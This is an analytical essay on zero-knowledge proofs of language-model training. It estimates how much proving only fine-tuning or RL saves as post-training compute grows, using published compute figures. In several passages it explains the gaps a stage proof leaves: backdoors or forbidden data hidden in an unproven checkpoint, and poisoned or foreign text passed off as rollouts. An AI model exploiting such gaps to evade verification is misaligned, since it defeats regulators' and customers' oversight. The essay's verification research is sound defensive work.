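# The growing share of post-training compute and what it saves to prove only the fine-tuning stage

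## What it means to prove a training stage

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model resulted from running a declared training procedure on a particular set of data. The developer produces the proof, and an outsider can check it without seeing the data or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Such a proof is called zero-knowledge because the person checking it learns only that the statement is true.

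People concerned with regulation want these proofs, and so do customers who pay someone else to adapt a model for them. The EU AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold of around 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a training run) for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators have no technical way to check such figures and depend on developers' own reports. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) write in *ReplayAudit* that a customer who pays for fine-tuning gets back a model and a plausible training curve, neither of which establishes that the provider did the agreed work.

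The obstacle to proving training is the computation it takes. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, put the overhead of general-purpose systems with very short proofs at a thousand times the training time or more. The training proofs that researchers have built for large language models cover only fine-tuning, a late stage, so the earlier stages must be taken on trust. That is a good tradeoff if fine-tuning is a small part of the total computation, but developers have lately been putting much more computation into the late stages.

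### The stages of training

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model is fluent and knowledgeable but follows instructions poorly. Many developers then continue next-token training on more carefully chosen text, such as mathematics, code or long documents. This stage is called mid-training or continued pretraining.

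In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good responses. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, note that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise the same next-token loss, except that fine-tuning counts only the tokens of the response. In preference training, people or other models compare responses, and the updates push the model towards the ones they prefer.

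In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own attempts at a task, known as rollouts, a scorer grades them, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a model trained on human preferences, so preference training and RL overlap. For mathematics or programming, it can be a program that compares the answer with a known one or runs the code. In either case, part of the computation goes into generating the text the model trains on, which does not exist beforehand.

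Post-training is the usual word for everything that happens after the base model exists. People disagree about when that is.

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, distinguish mid-training from post-training by objective. In mid-training the model still learns to predict the next token, whereas post-training uses the specialised objectives of supervised fine-tuning and RL. They also found that developers use the word mid-training for different things. For Phi-3.5 it meant adding multilingual and long-context data, for Yi-Lightning a transitional period of controlled shifts in the data, and for OLMo 2 a falling learning rate combined with a new data mixture.

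Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that midtraining has no standard definition. They themselves introduce it as pretraining broken into two or more stages, then a page later define it as a phase between pretraining and post-training. Its compute counts as pretraining under the first definition, but as neither pretraining nor post-training under the second. *OctoThinker* (2025) also treats mid-training as an intermediate phase, with compute and data needs between those of pretraining and post-training. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe a series of phases that improve the data, adapt the learning-rate schedule and lengthen the context, which sounds much like the end of pretraining.

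Tu and colleagues treat continued pretraining as a separate practice, in which a developer trains on specialist text without keeping the original data mixture or the state of the optimiser. Liu and colleagues treat it as the limiting case of midtraining, with no general text left in the mixture, and add that in practice both are just more next-token prediction. Where post-training ends is also unclear. Among the earlier surveys that *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists under post-training, one includes methods for making models more efficient, and another includes the computation a finished model does while answering, which is not training.

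These labels can change the numbers a lot. Suppose a run spends 90 units of compute on general pretraining, 8 on mid-training and 2 on fine-tuning and RL. Post-training compute is then 2% of pretraining compute (2/98) if mid-training counts as pretraining, and 11% (10/90) if it counts as post-training. Mid-training fits better with pretraining because the computation is the same, and any ratio that puts it elsewhere needs a note.

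### How a proof of training works

Garg and colleagues formulated the notion of a zero-knowledge proof of training. The prover shows that it holds a model matching one published commitment and a dataset matching another, and that it obtained the model by running a specified learning algorithm on the dataset.

A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large piece of data. A common way to make one is with a Merkle tree. The prover hashes each chunk of the data into a short digest, then repeatedly hashes the digests together in pairs until only one remains. Changing any chunk would change that last digest, so the prover can't swap the data later without detection. The prover can also open the commitment at a chosen place to show that the chunk there belongs to it.

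Before training starts, the prover commits to the data and the starting weights and declares the rest of the recipe: the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. The weights are only part of a run's state. In ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues also record the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generator, and the run's position in the learning-rate schedule and in the data, because omitting any of these can change the run while the visible weights still look plausible.

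Training then repeats one operation many times. In the notation of Liang and colleagues, slightly simplified, each step computes

θ(t+1) = Opt(θ(t), g(t), η(t), s(t))

where θ(t) stands for the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient, η(t) for the learning rate and s(t) for the optimiser's internal state. To get the gradient, the computer runs a forward pass, in which a batch of text goes through the model and produces a loss, and then a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each weight would change that loss. The optimiser update follows.

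*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how to prove a training step. The prover rewrites the whole step as a very large set of equations over a finite field, for example whole numbers modulo a prime, and shows that it knows a value for every intermediate quantity such that all the equations hold. Most of the equations come from matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge that a cheating prover would almost certainly fail. For functions that are awkward to write as arithmetic, such as exponentials, the prover shows that every input and output pair it used appears in a table of permitted pairs.

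Each step must also start from the weights that the previous step produced. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) prove this by recursion in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. After every step, their system, Kaizen, outputs a commitment to the current model and a proof that covers the entire run so far. For an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, the proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to verify, regardless of how many steps the run had.

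The verifier's work stays small, but every extra training step gives the prover another forward pass, backward pass and update to prove. Liang and colleagues conclude that proving time grows with the length of the run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists further reasons why training is much harder to prove than inference (running a finished model): training takes a long time, carries state from step to step and often involves randomness. Proving only a short part of training is attractive because a longer run takes more work to prove.

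A valid proof establishes only that the declared arithmetic ran on the committed data. If the developer committed to poisoned data, the proof is still valid. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise a subtler objection to existing systems, which first convert the model to fixed-point numbers. The actual chips use floating point with hardware-specific rounding, so the proof covers a computation similar but not identical to the one that took place.

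### What a stage proof takes as given

A stage proof covers one stage of training. It begins at a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and the prover commits to that checkpoint without showing where it came from. A whole-run proof covers every stage and begins at random initial weights, so there is no earlier training to hide. Xia and colleagues observe in ReplayAudit that a valid hash does not certify the history before a checkpoint.

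Somebody else has to vouch for the starting point. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, begin from a public model that anyone can inspect. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, assume a trusted provider who releases the base model together with its commitment, and treat only the fine-tuner as a possible cheat. (They prove something weaker than training, namely that the new model differs from the old one only in permitted ways.)

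How much a proof of the fine-tuning stage leaves open depends on who is checking whom. If a bank hires a contractor to adapt an openly available model, the bank already has the base model and has accepted it, so only the contractor's work is in doubt and a stage proof covers it. A stage proof covers less for a regulator checking a company that did its own pretraining. If the company pretrained on forbidden data or planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), the fault is in the starting checkpoint, and even a flawless proof of fine-tuning can leave it there. A stage proof also can't bound the total compute of the run, which is the quantity in the EU threshold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that "if pre-training is not verifiable, nothing downstream is", which seems right for the regulator but is too strong for the bank.

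### The assumption that fine-tuning is cheap

The argument that proving only the fine-tuning stage saves a lot of compute assumes that fine-tuning is a small part of the training compute. This was once clearly true, and the best-known figures come from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on demonstrations written by people, then trained it with RL against a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The paper measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

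| Training run | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.65% |
| Both post-training runs | 64.9 | 1.78% |

The post-to-pre ratio, r, which is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute, was therefore about 1.8%. A proof of the whole run would have had to cover about 57 times as much computation as a proof of the two later runs. The figures do not list reward model training separately, so the true ratio was slightly higher. The paper rightly called the cost of alignment "modest relative to pretraining". Even then, RL took about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning.

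Papers on fine-tuning proofs rarely state the assumption outright. Garg and colleagues come fairly close. They suggest proving the fine-tuning of a small network on top of a large pretrained one, with the large model's output as a committed input, and mention that such fine-tuning works with smaller networks and datasets. Shang and colleagues say only that starting from a pretrained model reduces the cost of training. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*, never compare fine-tuning with pretraining, and they call fine-tuning computationally demanding. They want proofs because customers hand the work to providers they have no reason to trust.

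Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue for proving pretraining first, partly because they describe it as the largest single block of frontier training compute. Their design does not yet cover RL, which they acknowledge matters more and more to what frontier models can do. If RL became the largest block, the compute argument would favor proving RL first, but their argument about trust in the starting checkpoint would still hold.

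The assumption is mostly implicit in what researchers chose to prove. Their technical reasons are sound, but they concern the number of weights that change rather than the length of the stage. VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning both use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains only a small add-on to its weight matrices. In their review of proving overhead, Xia and colleagues call methods of this sort the "natural starting point" because the large base model stays fixed. But every token still has to pass through the whole frozen model, so the amount of computation to prove depends on the number of tokens. Dataset size is an unreliable guide to that number. Liu and colleagues write that post-training data is often orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining data, which is a fair description of a fixed set of examples. In RL, however, a modest list of problems can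 yield an enormous amount of generated text, since the model may attempt each problem many times and at length.

The InstructGPT ratio is more than four years old and comes from a model that did not do long reasoning or act as an agent. How much compute do developers now use after training the base model, relative to what they used to train it? At that ratio, how much less work is it still to prove only the fine-tuning stage than the whole run?

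## How the saving depends on the share of compute

Suppose pretraining takes C_pre operations and post-training takes C_post. The proving overhead, as a multiple of the training computation, may differ between stages, so write it as k_pre for pretraining and k_post for post-training. A whole-run proof then costs k_pre·C_pre + k_post·C_post, while a proof of post-training alone costs k_post·C_post. Dividing the whole-run cost by the stage cost gives the saving factor:

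S = 1 + (k_pre / k_post) × (1 / r)

The ratio of post-training to pre-training compute is r = C_post / C_pre. If the proving overhead per operation is the same in both stages, it cancels, and the saving is S = 1 + 1/r = 1/s, where s is post-training's share of all training compute.

| Post-training share, s | Post-to-pre ratio, r | Saving factor, S | Proving work avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 100 | 99% |
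| 10% | 11% | 10 | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 2 | 50% |
| 85% | 567% | 1.18 | 15% |

Developers usually report r, the post-training compute as a percentage of pretraining compute, which is easy to confuse with s. A figure above 100% can only be r, but a lower one could be either. The confusion matters little when the figure is small, since 10% means S = 11 if it is r and S = 10 if it is s. It matters more at 50%, where S is 3 if the figure is r and 2 if it is s.

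The saving factor S does not show how much computation a stage proof requires. If a developer holds pretraining at 10^25 FLOP and raises post-training from 10^23 to 10^25, S drops from 101 to 2. The stage proof still avoids the same amount of work, namely proving pretraining, but it now requires a hundred times more computation itself. At the thousandfold overhead that Garg and colleagues give for general-purpose systems, it grows from 10^26 to 10^28 operations, or from ten times the pretraining run to a thousand times. Growth in post-training can therefore make a stage proof impractical, whatever its ratio to a whole-run proof.

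The formula includes a separate pretraining proof for every model. A developer who builds several models on one base could prove the base's pretraining once and spread that work across the models.

### From GPU-hours to operations

A published ratio may be in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in operations, and for RL the two can differ a lot. The conversion is

operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

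where utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the workload achieves. If both stages run on the same chips in the same number format, the peak speed cancels. The ratio in operations is then the ratio in GPU-hours multiplied by RL's utilisation and divided by pretraining's.

Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilisation of 0.15–0.35 for pretraining and 0.05–0.20 for RL in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. At the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.125, a developer who spends equal GPU-hours on the two stages has r = 0.5 in operations, so S is 3 instead of 2.

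| Equal GPU-hours, with utilisation of | r in operations | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 in both stages | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 pretraining, 0.125 RL (midpoints) | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.35 pretraining, 0.05 RL | 0.14 | 8 |
| 0.15 pretraining, 0.20 RL | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 pretraining, 0.055 RL (appendix midpoint) | 0.22 | 5.5 |

The last row is there because the article is inconsistent. Its appendix on the simulation gives 0.01–0.10 for RL and treats the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles, so the true values could lie outside the ranges. The ranges are assumptions about one type of chip, not measurements. If only the GPU-hour ratio is known, S is uncertain by a factor of about four.

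RL utilisation is low mainly because of how models generate text. To produce one token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and does one multiplication and one addition with each, then reads them all again for the next token. Chips calculate much faster than they read. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines the standard remedy of generating many sequences at once, so that they share each reading of the weights. But each sequence has its own cache of intermediate results, which takes up memory and reading time, so throughput levels off, and memory may run out even before that. Training processes whole texts in parallel, so its speed is limited by arithmetic instead of memory reads.

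GPUs also lose time waiting in synchronous RL, because the weight update cannot start until the longest rollout in the batch finishes. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that waiting for the slowest worker wasted half the GPU time on average in the trace of one run.

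Generation therefore takes up about half or more of the time in each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured 49% of step time on ordinary production-style responses and 58% on longer chains of reasoning, and cites earlier measurements from about 70% to over 90%. Response length explains much of the spread. *History Rhymes* measured 84% for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% once the limit reached 32,000.

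A proof doesn't have to include any of this waiting. Generation is sequential because each token depends on the ones before it, but the whole text exists by the time anyone writes a proof. The prover can run the text through the model in one parallel pass, as in training, to get the model's probabilities at every position. It then shows that each token is the one that sampling with the committed random numbers would have produced. Speculative decoding already uses this kind of parallel pass to speed up generation. As *Beat the long tail* (2025) describes it, the system drafts several tokens with little compute and the model verifies them in parallel.

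Speculative decoding also illustrates that the work needed for a proof depends much more on the number of operations than on GPU-hours. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), it made whole RL steps 1.41 and 1.35 times faster in two settings, with no visible difference in the accuracy curves. This cut GPU-hours by more than a quarter, but the amount to prove would have stayed about the same, because a proof can ignore the drafts and cover only the final text.

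The largest agentic runs complicate the proof. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes RL in which generation continues while the weights change, so a single rollout can span several versions of the model. Within a turn, the new weights use a cache computed by the old weights. At the next turn, the system reprocesses all the earlier text with the new weights. A single pass with one set of weights can't reproduce such a rollout, so the prover would have to split it at each version change, commit to the cached values and also prove the reprocessing. If the weights changed five times at even intervals during a rollout, with a new turn after each change, the reprocessing would total two and a half extra passes over the full text.

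### Counting the operations in RL

A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters the token passes through, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much. So generating a token costs about 2N and training on it costs about 6N. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) keeps the two token counts separate:

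C ≈ 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on)

If the developer trains on every rollout, weight updates account for 6 of every 8 operations, or 75%. Generation accounts for the other 25%, though it takes most of the hours. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) gives a worked example for a model with 4 billion parameters, with 0.349 × 10^18 operations for generation and 1.072 × 10^18 for updates. The updates' share is slightly more than 75% in this example because they also cover the prompt.

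Developers do not always train on everything the model generates. Most of these counts assume GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at the same problem and the update depends on how each one scored relative to its group. Gholipour and colleagues explain that the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all receive the same reward, though the group has used its full generation budget. Reflection AI also discards rollouts that miss a deadline. If a developer keeps one rollout in four, it generates four tokens (8N) for each token it trains on (6N), and updates fall to 43% of the combined compute. If it keeps one in three, updates and generation use equal compute. Reusing old rollouts, as in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), raises the updates' share.

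Many RL methods also compare the model with a frozen reference copy to stop it drifting too far, which adds a forward pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts 10N per token, or 8N without the reference model. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also counts 10N, with no reference model but with a separate pass that recomputes the probabilities of the generated tokens. A run with both extra passes takes 12N per token, a figure that *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also gives.

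| RL set-up | Operations per generated token | Share spent on updates |
|---|---|---|
| Every rollout trained on once | 8N | 75% |
| One rollout in four kept | 3.5N | 43% |
| Every rollout trained on twice | 14N | 86% |
| Every rollout once, with a reference model | 10N | 60% |
| The same, with probabilities recomputed | 12N | 50% |
| PPO with a reference model and an equal-sized critic | 16N | 75% |

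PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older method that also trains a critic, a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going. *Neural Thickets* (2026) puts PPO at 14N and GRPO at 8N with a reference model, but leaves out generation, which adds 2N to each. Such omissions are common. *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that the utilisation figure in verl, a widely used RL program, covers only policy updates. A total calculated from that figure leaves out the rollouts and reference passes, which together make up 40% of the compute.

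Whether a reference model belongs in the count depends partly on how hard the problems are. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) got the best results on easy problems with a penalty for drifting from the base model and a bonus for variety, but on hard problems the two terms made training unstable. They also found that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. More rollouts per problem raise r but don't change the split between generation and updates, as long as the developer trains on all of them.

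A learned reward model needs only a forward pass, but it may be larger than the model in training. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters by RL. In the runs with the highest reward, updates took about 72% of the compute when simple rules gave the rewards, and about 44% when a reward model with 7 billion parameters did. Putting 2 and 6 operations into their formula gives 72% and 43% without any experiment. The share therefore drops almost entirely because the reward model's operations add to the total, which tells us little about how best to train. Wilhelm and Kao warn against reading the drop as a sign that such rewards require less learning. Distillation from a larger teacher reduces the share of updates in the same way. With a teacher ten times the size of the student, the teacher's pass alone takes 20N operations,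 and updates shrink to a fifth of the total.

These counts also turn numbers of tokens into r. Pretraining costs 6N per token, so RL at 8N gives

r = (8/6) × (tokens generated / pretraining tokens)

If a model is pretrained on 20 trillion tokens and generates 1 trillion during RL, r is 6.7% and S is 16. Counting RL compute as 12N per token instead raises r to 10% and lowers S to 11, so the accounting convention changes the saving by almost a third.

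N cancels here as long as both stages train the same model, even a sparse one, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion per token, so its N is 23.4 billion. This distinction matters when training also involves other models, because a dense judge with 70 billion parameters would use three times as much compute per token as Beam.

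The approximation fails for long rollouts because it leaves out attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) adds a term for attention that grows with sequence length. By that formula, in a dense model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention takes more compute than everything else combined beyond about 27,000 tokens, or about twice that if only comparisons with earlier tokens are counted. A sparse model with the same layers reaches that point at a shorter length because it has fewer active parameters. Reflection AI puts attention at only about 2% of operations in Beam's pretraining, but agentic rollouts are much longer than typical pretraining documents, so estimating r from token counts alone probably gives too low a value for them.

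Generation can take a much larger share of GPU-hours than of operations, as Beam's hardware shows. During RL, Reflection AI ran between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs on generation for each GPU on training, so generation occupied roughly 80% or more of the chips. If the company had trained on every token it generated, the generating GPUs would have done a quarter of the useful arithmetic, and each training GPU would have done 12 to 16 times as much as each generating one. The real gap is smaller, because the company discarded some rollouts and the generating GPUs also had to reprocess earlier text. The company reports utilisation of 18–21% for pretraining but gives no figure for RL.

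### Leaving the rollouts out of the proof

A prover could commit to the rollouts and their rewards as if they were an ordinary dataset, and prove only the weight updates. This removes a quarter of the RL work to be proved if the developer trains on every rollout, and 57% if the developer keeps one in four. The saving is larger with a big reward model, provided the verifier also accepts the rewards without proof.

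If the developer proves only the fine-tuning stage, a verifier knows that the updates followed from the committed text and scores, but not that the model wrote the text or that the scores came from the declared tests. The developer could have pasted in the outputs of a competitor's model, or examples written to plant a backdoor, and labelled them rollouts. The proof therefore shows only fine-tuning on weighted examples of unknown origin, which is much less than a proof of RL. Any compute total it establishes also excludes the compute used for generation, which matters if a regulator wants to check the run against a threshold.

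A compromise is to prove only the rollouts that the developer trained on. If the developer keeps one in four, this takes 8 parts of compute, compared with 14 for the full proof. The verifier learns that the model wrote the training text, but not how the developer chose it. A developer could still abuse this by generating enough attempts to select for almost any habit the model occasionally shows.

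Taking the rollouts as given may be good enough for a bank that hired a contractor, if the bank can open the committed data and read some of it. A regulator worried about hidden training objectives would want the proof to cover at least the kept rollouts and the rewards. One way to add the rewards back is to prove the scoring separately, and *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes verifiable reward models as a service.

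If both proofs take the rollouts as given, the stage proof also looks better relative to a whole-run proof, because both prove less about RL. At r = 1, the saving factor rises from 2 to 2.33 if the developer trained on every rollout, and to 3.33 if it kept one in four.

### Whether RL costs more to prove per operation

So far we have assumed that k_pre and k_post are equal, but there is no strong reason to expect that. In their survey of earlier work, Liao and colleagues separate proofs of a single forward pass from proofs of training, which involve a series of weight changes. RL needs both kinds, and its forward passes run through a model that keeps changing.

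A rollout proof has to cover the random choice of each token, which adds little work even though it involves comparisons that are awkward to write as equations. Beam, for example, picks only from the most likely tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. Its vocabulary has about 152,000 entries, while a forward pass on one token takes about 47 billion operations. Even if each entry took a thousand times as much work to prove as an ordinary operation, sampling would add only about 0.3% to the work of proving the forward pass.

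Long contexts add even more work for the prover. Attention uses an exponential to turn each comparison between two tokens into a weight, and the prover has to check each exponential against a table. The number of these checks grows with the square of the length, so a long rollout needs more of these compute-intensive checks per token than a short pretraining document does.

Numerical mismatch is another problem. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical weights. A proof system's arithmetic would produce a third set of probabilities. Where two tokens are nearly tied, that arithmetic might select a different token from the one the model produced, and everything after it would differ. Either the proof must tolerate small discrepancies, which leaves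 some room to cheat, or the developer must generate text in the proof's arithmetic, which is slow. In sparse models, the same small differences can also change which parameters a token passes through. Reflection AI deals with this by recording which parameters each token uses during generation and using the same ones in training. A prover would have to commit to that record.

N also excludes the work done when agents run programs, search the web and call tools. Reflection AI spread the sandboxes for this work over more than 20 computing clusters. Proving that a test suite ran means proving the execution of an ordinary program rather than matrix multiplication. A prover would most likely take the tools' outputs as given.

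Some features of RL reduce the work needed to prove it. Generation has no backward pass or optimiser update, so the prover has fewer intermediate values to account for. All the attempts at one problem share a prompt, and if they also use the same weights, the prover could prove the computation on that prompt just once. If the weights are the same and the arithmetic matches, the extra pass that recomputes token probabilities repeats the one that proves the rollout, so a proof needs only one of them. Reflection AI also recomputes intermediate results to save memory during RL on long contexts, but this adds nothing to prove.

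RL for long agentic tasks probably takes more compute to prove per operation than pretraining, while RL on short mathematics problems may not. How much this matters depends on r. At r = 1, S falls from 2 to 1.5 if RL takes twice as much compute to prove per operation as pretraining, and rises to 3 if it takes half as much. At InstructGPT's ratio of 1.8%, the same two assumptions give an S of 29 and 113, so proving only the fine-tuning stage takes far less compute in either case.

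## Compute figures in published training reports

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes some of its training compute figures along with its models' weights, so its reports show post-training growing within one line of models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, both built on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran RL on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of pretraining compute, which gives an S of about 28. That percentage implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining, which is consistent with the 2.788 million for V3's full training that *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes from DeepSeek's paper.

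R1 alone took 41,000 GPU-hours, which gives an r of 1.5% and an S of 66. DeepSeek's total of 147,000 also includes R1-Zero and 5,000 GPU-hours for making the fine-tuning data, which raises r to 5.5% and lowers S to 19. A proof that starts from the V3 base and accepts the fine-tuning data as given would have to cover only the 41,000 GPU-hours. The total excludes DeepSeek's trials on a smaller model.

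By December 2025 the share was larger. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost", so S is at most about 11. If pretraining still took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, post-training took at least 270,000, nearly twice the R1 total. But DeepSeek doesn't explain what it counts as pretraining or post-training. Before post-training, it trained the model on another 946 billion tokens to introduce a form of attention that needs less compute, which the pretraining figure may or may not include. "Cost" could also mean GPU-hours, money or operations.

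*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives no newer ratio of post-training to pretraining compute in its accounts of the two stages, but it includes enough to estimate the pretraining compute. The larger model, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. Post-training compute equal to 3.1% of that would bring the total above the threshold. The estimate leaves out attention, so pretraining alone may already exceed the threshold. A regulator checking this model against the threshold would need reliable figures for both stages.

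### Olmo 3, from GPUs and days to a ratio

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released the weights, data and code for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the number of GPUs and the running time for most training stages of the 32-billion-parameter model. Morrison, Smith and Strubell later published recorded GPU-hours for each stage in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). The table covers the reasoning version, Think.

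| Stage | GPUs and time | GPU-hours, calculated | GPU-hours, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 512 for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days | 977,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Mid-training | 1,024 for 1.5 days | 37,000 | 29,000 |
| Long-context training | 1,024 for 1 day | 25,000 | 23,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 512 for 36 hours | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Preference training | not enough detail | – | 700 |
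| RL | 224 for 5 days, then for 21 more | 140,000 | 96,000 |

The team tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 GPUs, and merged two of the resulting models, so the table counts two runs. If the first three rows are counted as pretraining, the calculated hours give the first release of Think an r of 4.4% and an S of 24. The team then continued its best RL run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra training raised r to 15% and lowered S to 7.6, with no change to the base model.

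The recorded hours give an r of 10.4% and an S of 10.6. They include 96,000 GPU-hours of RL, or about 18 days on 224 GPUs, which matches neither the first release nor the two periods together. Time lost to crashes may explain some of the difference between the recorded and calculated hours, because the calculated hours include it. Much of the recorded post-training compute went to long reasoning, since the Instruct version, which answers without it, has an r of 2.3% and an S of 45.

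All of these figures are in GPU-hours, and Olmo's RL did few operations per GPU-hour. The GPUs that updated the weights spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Morrison and colleagues report that these GPUs processed 18.7 billion tokens in 27,400 GPU-hours, or about 190 tokens per second for each GPU, compared with 1,960 in pretraining.

At 8N operations per token, RL took about 0.4% as many operations as pretraining, but 8.7% as many GPU-hours. Supervised fine-tuning adds 0.8%, so r is about 1.2% in operations and S is about 85. This r is probably too low, because the team discarded groups of rollouts that all received the same reward. If the model generated ten tokens for every token it trained on, and each fine-tuning run went through its data twice, r would be 2.9% and S would be 35, still more than three times the S from GPU-hours.

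Under these two assumptions, the RL GPUs ran at about 1.5% or 5% of their peak speed. Denain and Wu's main RL range of 5–20% looks too high for this run, and the 1–10% range in their appendix fits better.

GPU-hours also depend on the software. RL for the 7-billion-parameter Think model took about 15 days on the team's first system. The team later repeated the run on an improved system and got similar performance in 6 days.

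### Reports from other developers

*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Meituan used nearly 20% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, which gives an S of about 6. The model uses 27 billion parameters per token on average, and its base model trained on 20 trillion tokens, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). If the 20% refers to operations, it would be enough for about 3 trillion tokens of rollouts at 8N per token. If it refers to GPU-hours, the number of tokens is probably much smaller. Meituan says its RL system runs more than three times as fast as synchronous methods, so on a synchronous system the same RL could have taken about 60% as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

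Beam has the highest ratio. Reflection AI pretrained it on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours, then ran its main RL campaign on about 10,500 GPUs of the same type for about four weeks. If all of those GPUs ran throughout, RL took 7.1 million GPU-hours, so r is 2.2 and S is about 1.5. The company may have used fewer GPUs for part of that time, since it resized the training side during the run. Even if only half the GPUs were running on average, RL used more GPU-hours than pretraining.

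It is much less clear that Beam's RL used more operations than its pretraining. With the reported pretraining utilisation of 18–21% and Denain and Wu's range of 5–20% for RL, r is between 0.5 and 2.4 and S is between 1.4 and 2.9. If Beam's RL ran at only 1.5% of peak speed, as Olmo's may have, r would be about 0.17 and S about 7. Reflection AI probably achieved higher utilisation than that, since it built its system for a far larger run. The RL utilisation affects these estimates more than any uncertainty about the number of GPUs.

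*EngGPT2* (2026) is unusual in reporting compute in both GPU-hours and operations. Its developers calculated the compute to classify the model as general-purpose AI. Post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours (r = 1.6%, S = 63) and 3.6 × 10^20 of 5.7 × 10^22 operations (r = 0.6%, S = 158). The GPUs ran at 21% of peak speed in pretraining and about 8% in post-training, so r is about two and a half times as high in GPU-hours as in operations. This ratio is close to the factor of two from Denain and Wu's midpoints and far below the gap for Olmo.

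Some ratios look high only because the developer didn't do the original pretraining. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pretraining and 18,000 of post-training, which gives an r of 51% and an S of 3. These figures leave out the pretraining of the existing model that the developers started from, so S would be far higher for a proof that covered it. Only 763 of the post-training hours went to RL, so a high post-training share doesn't always mean a lot of RL.

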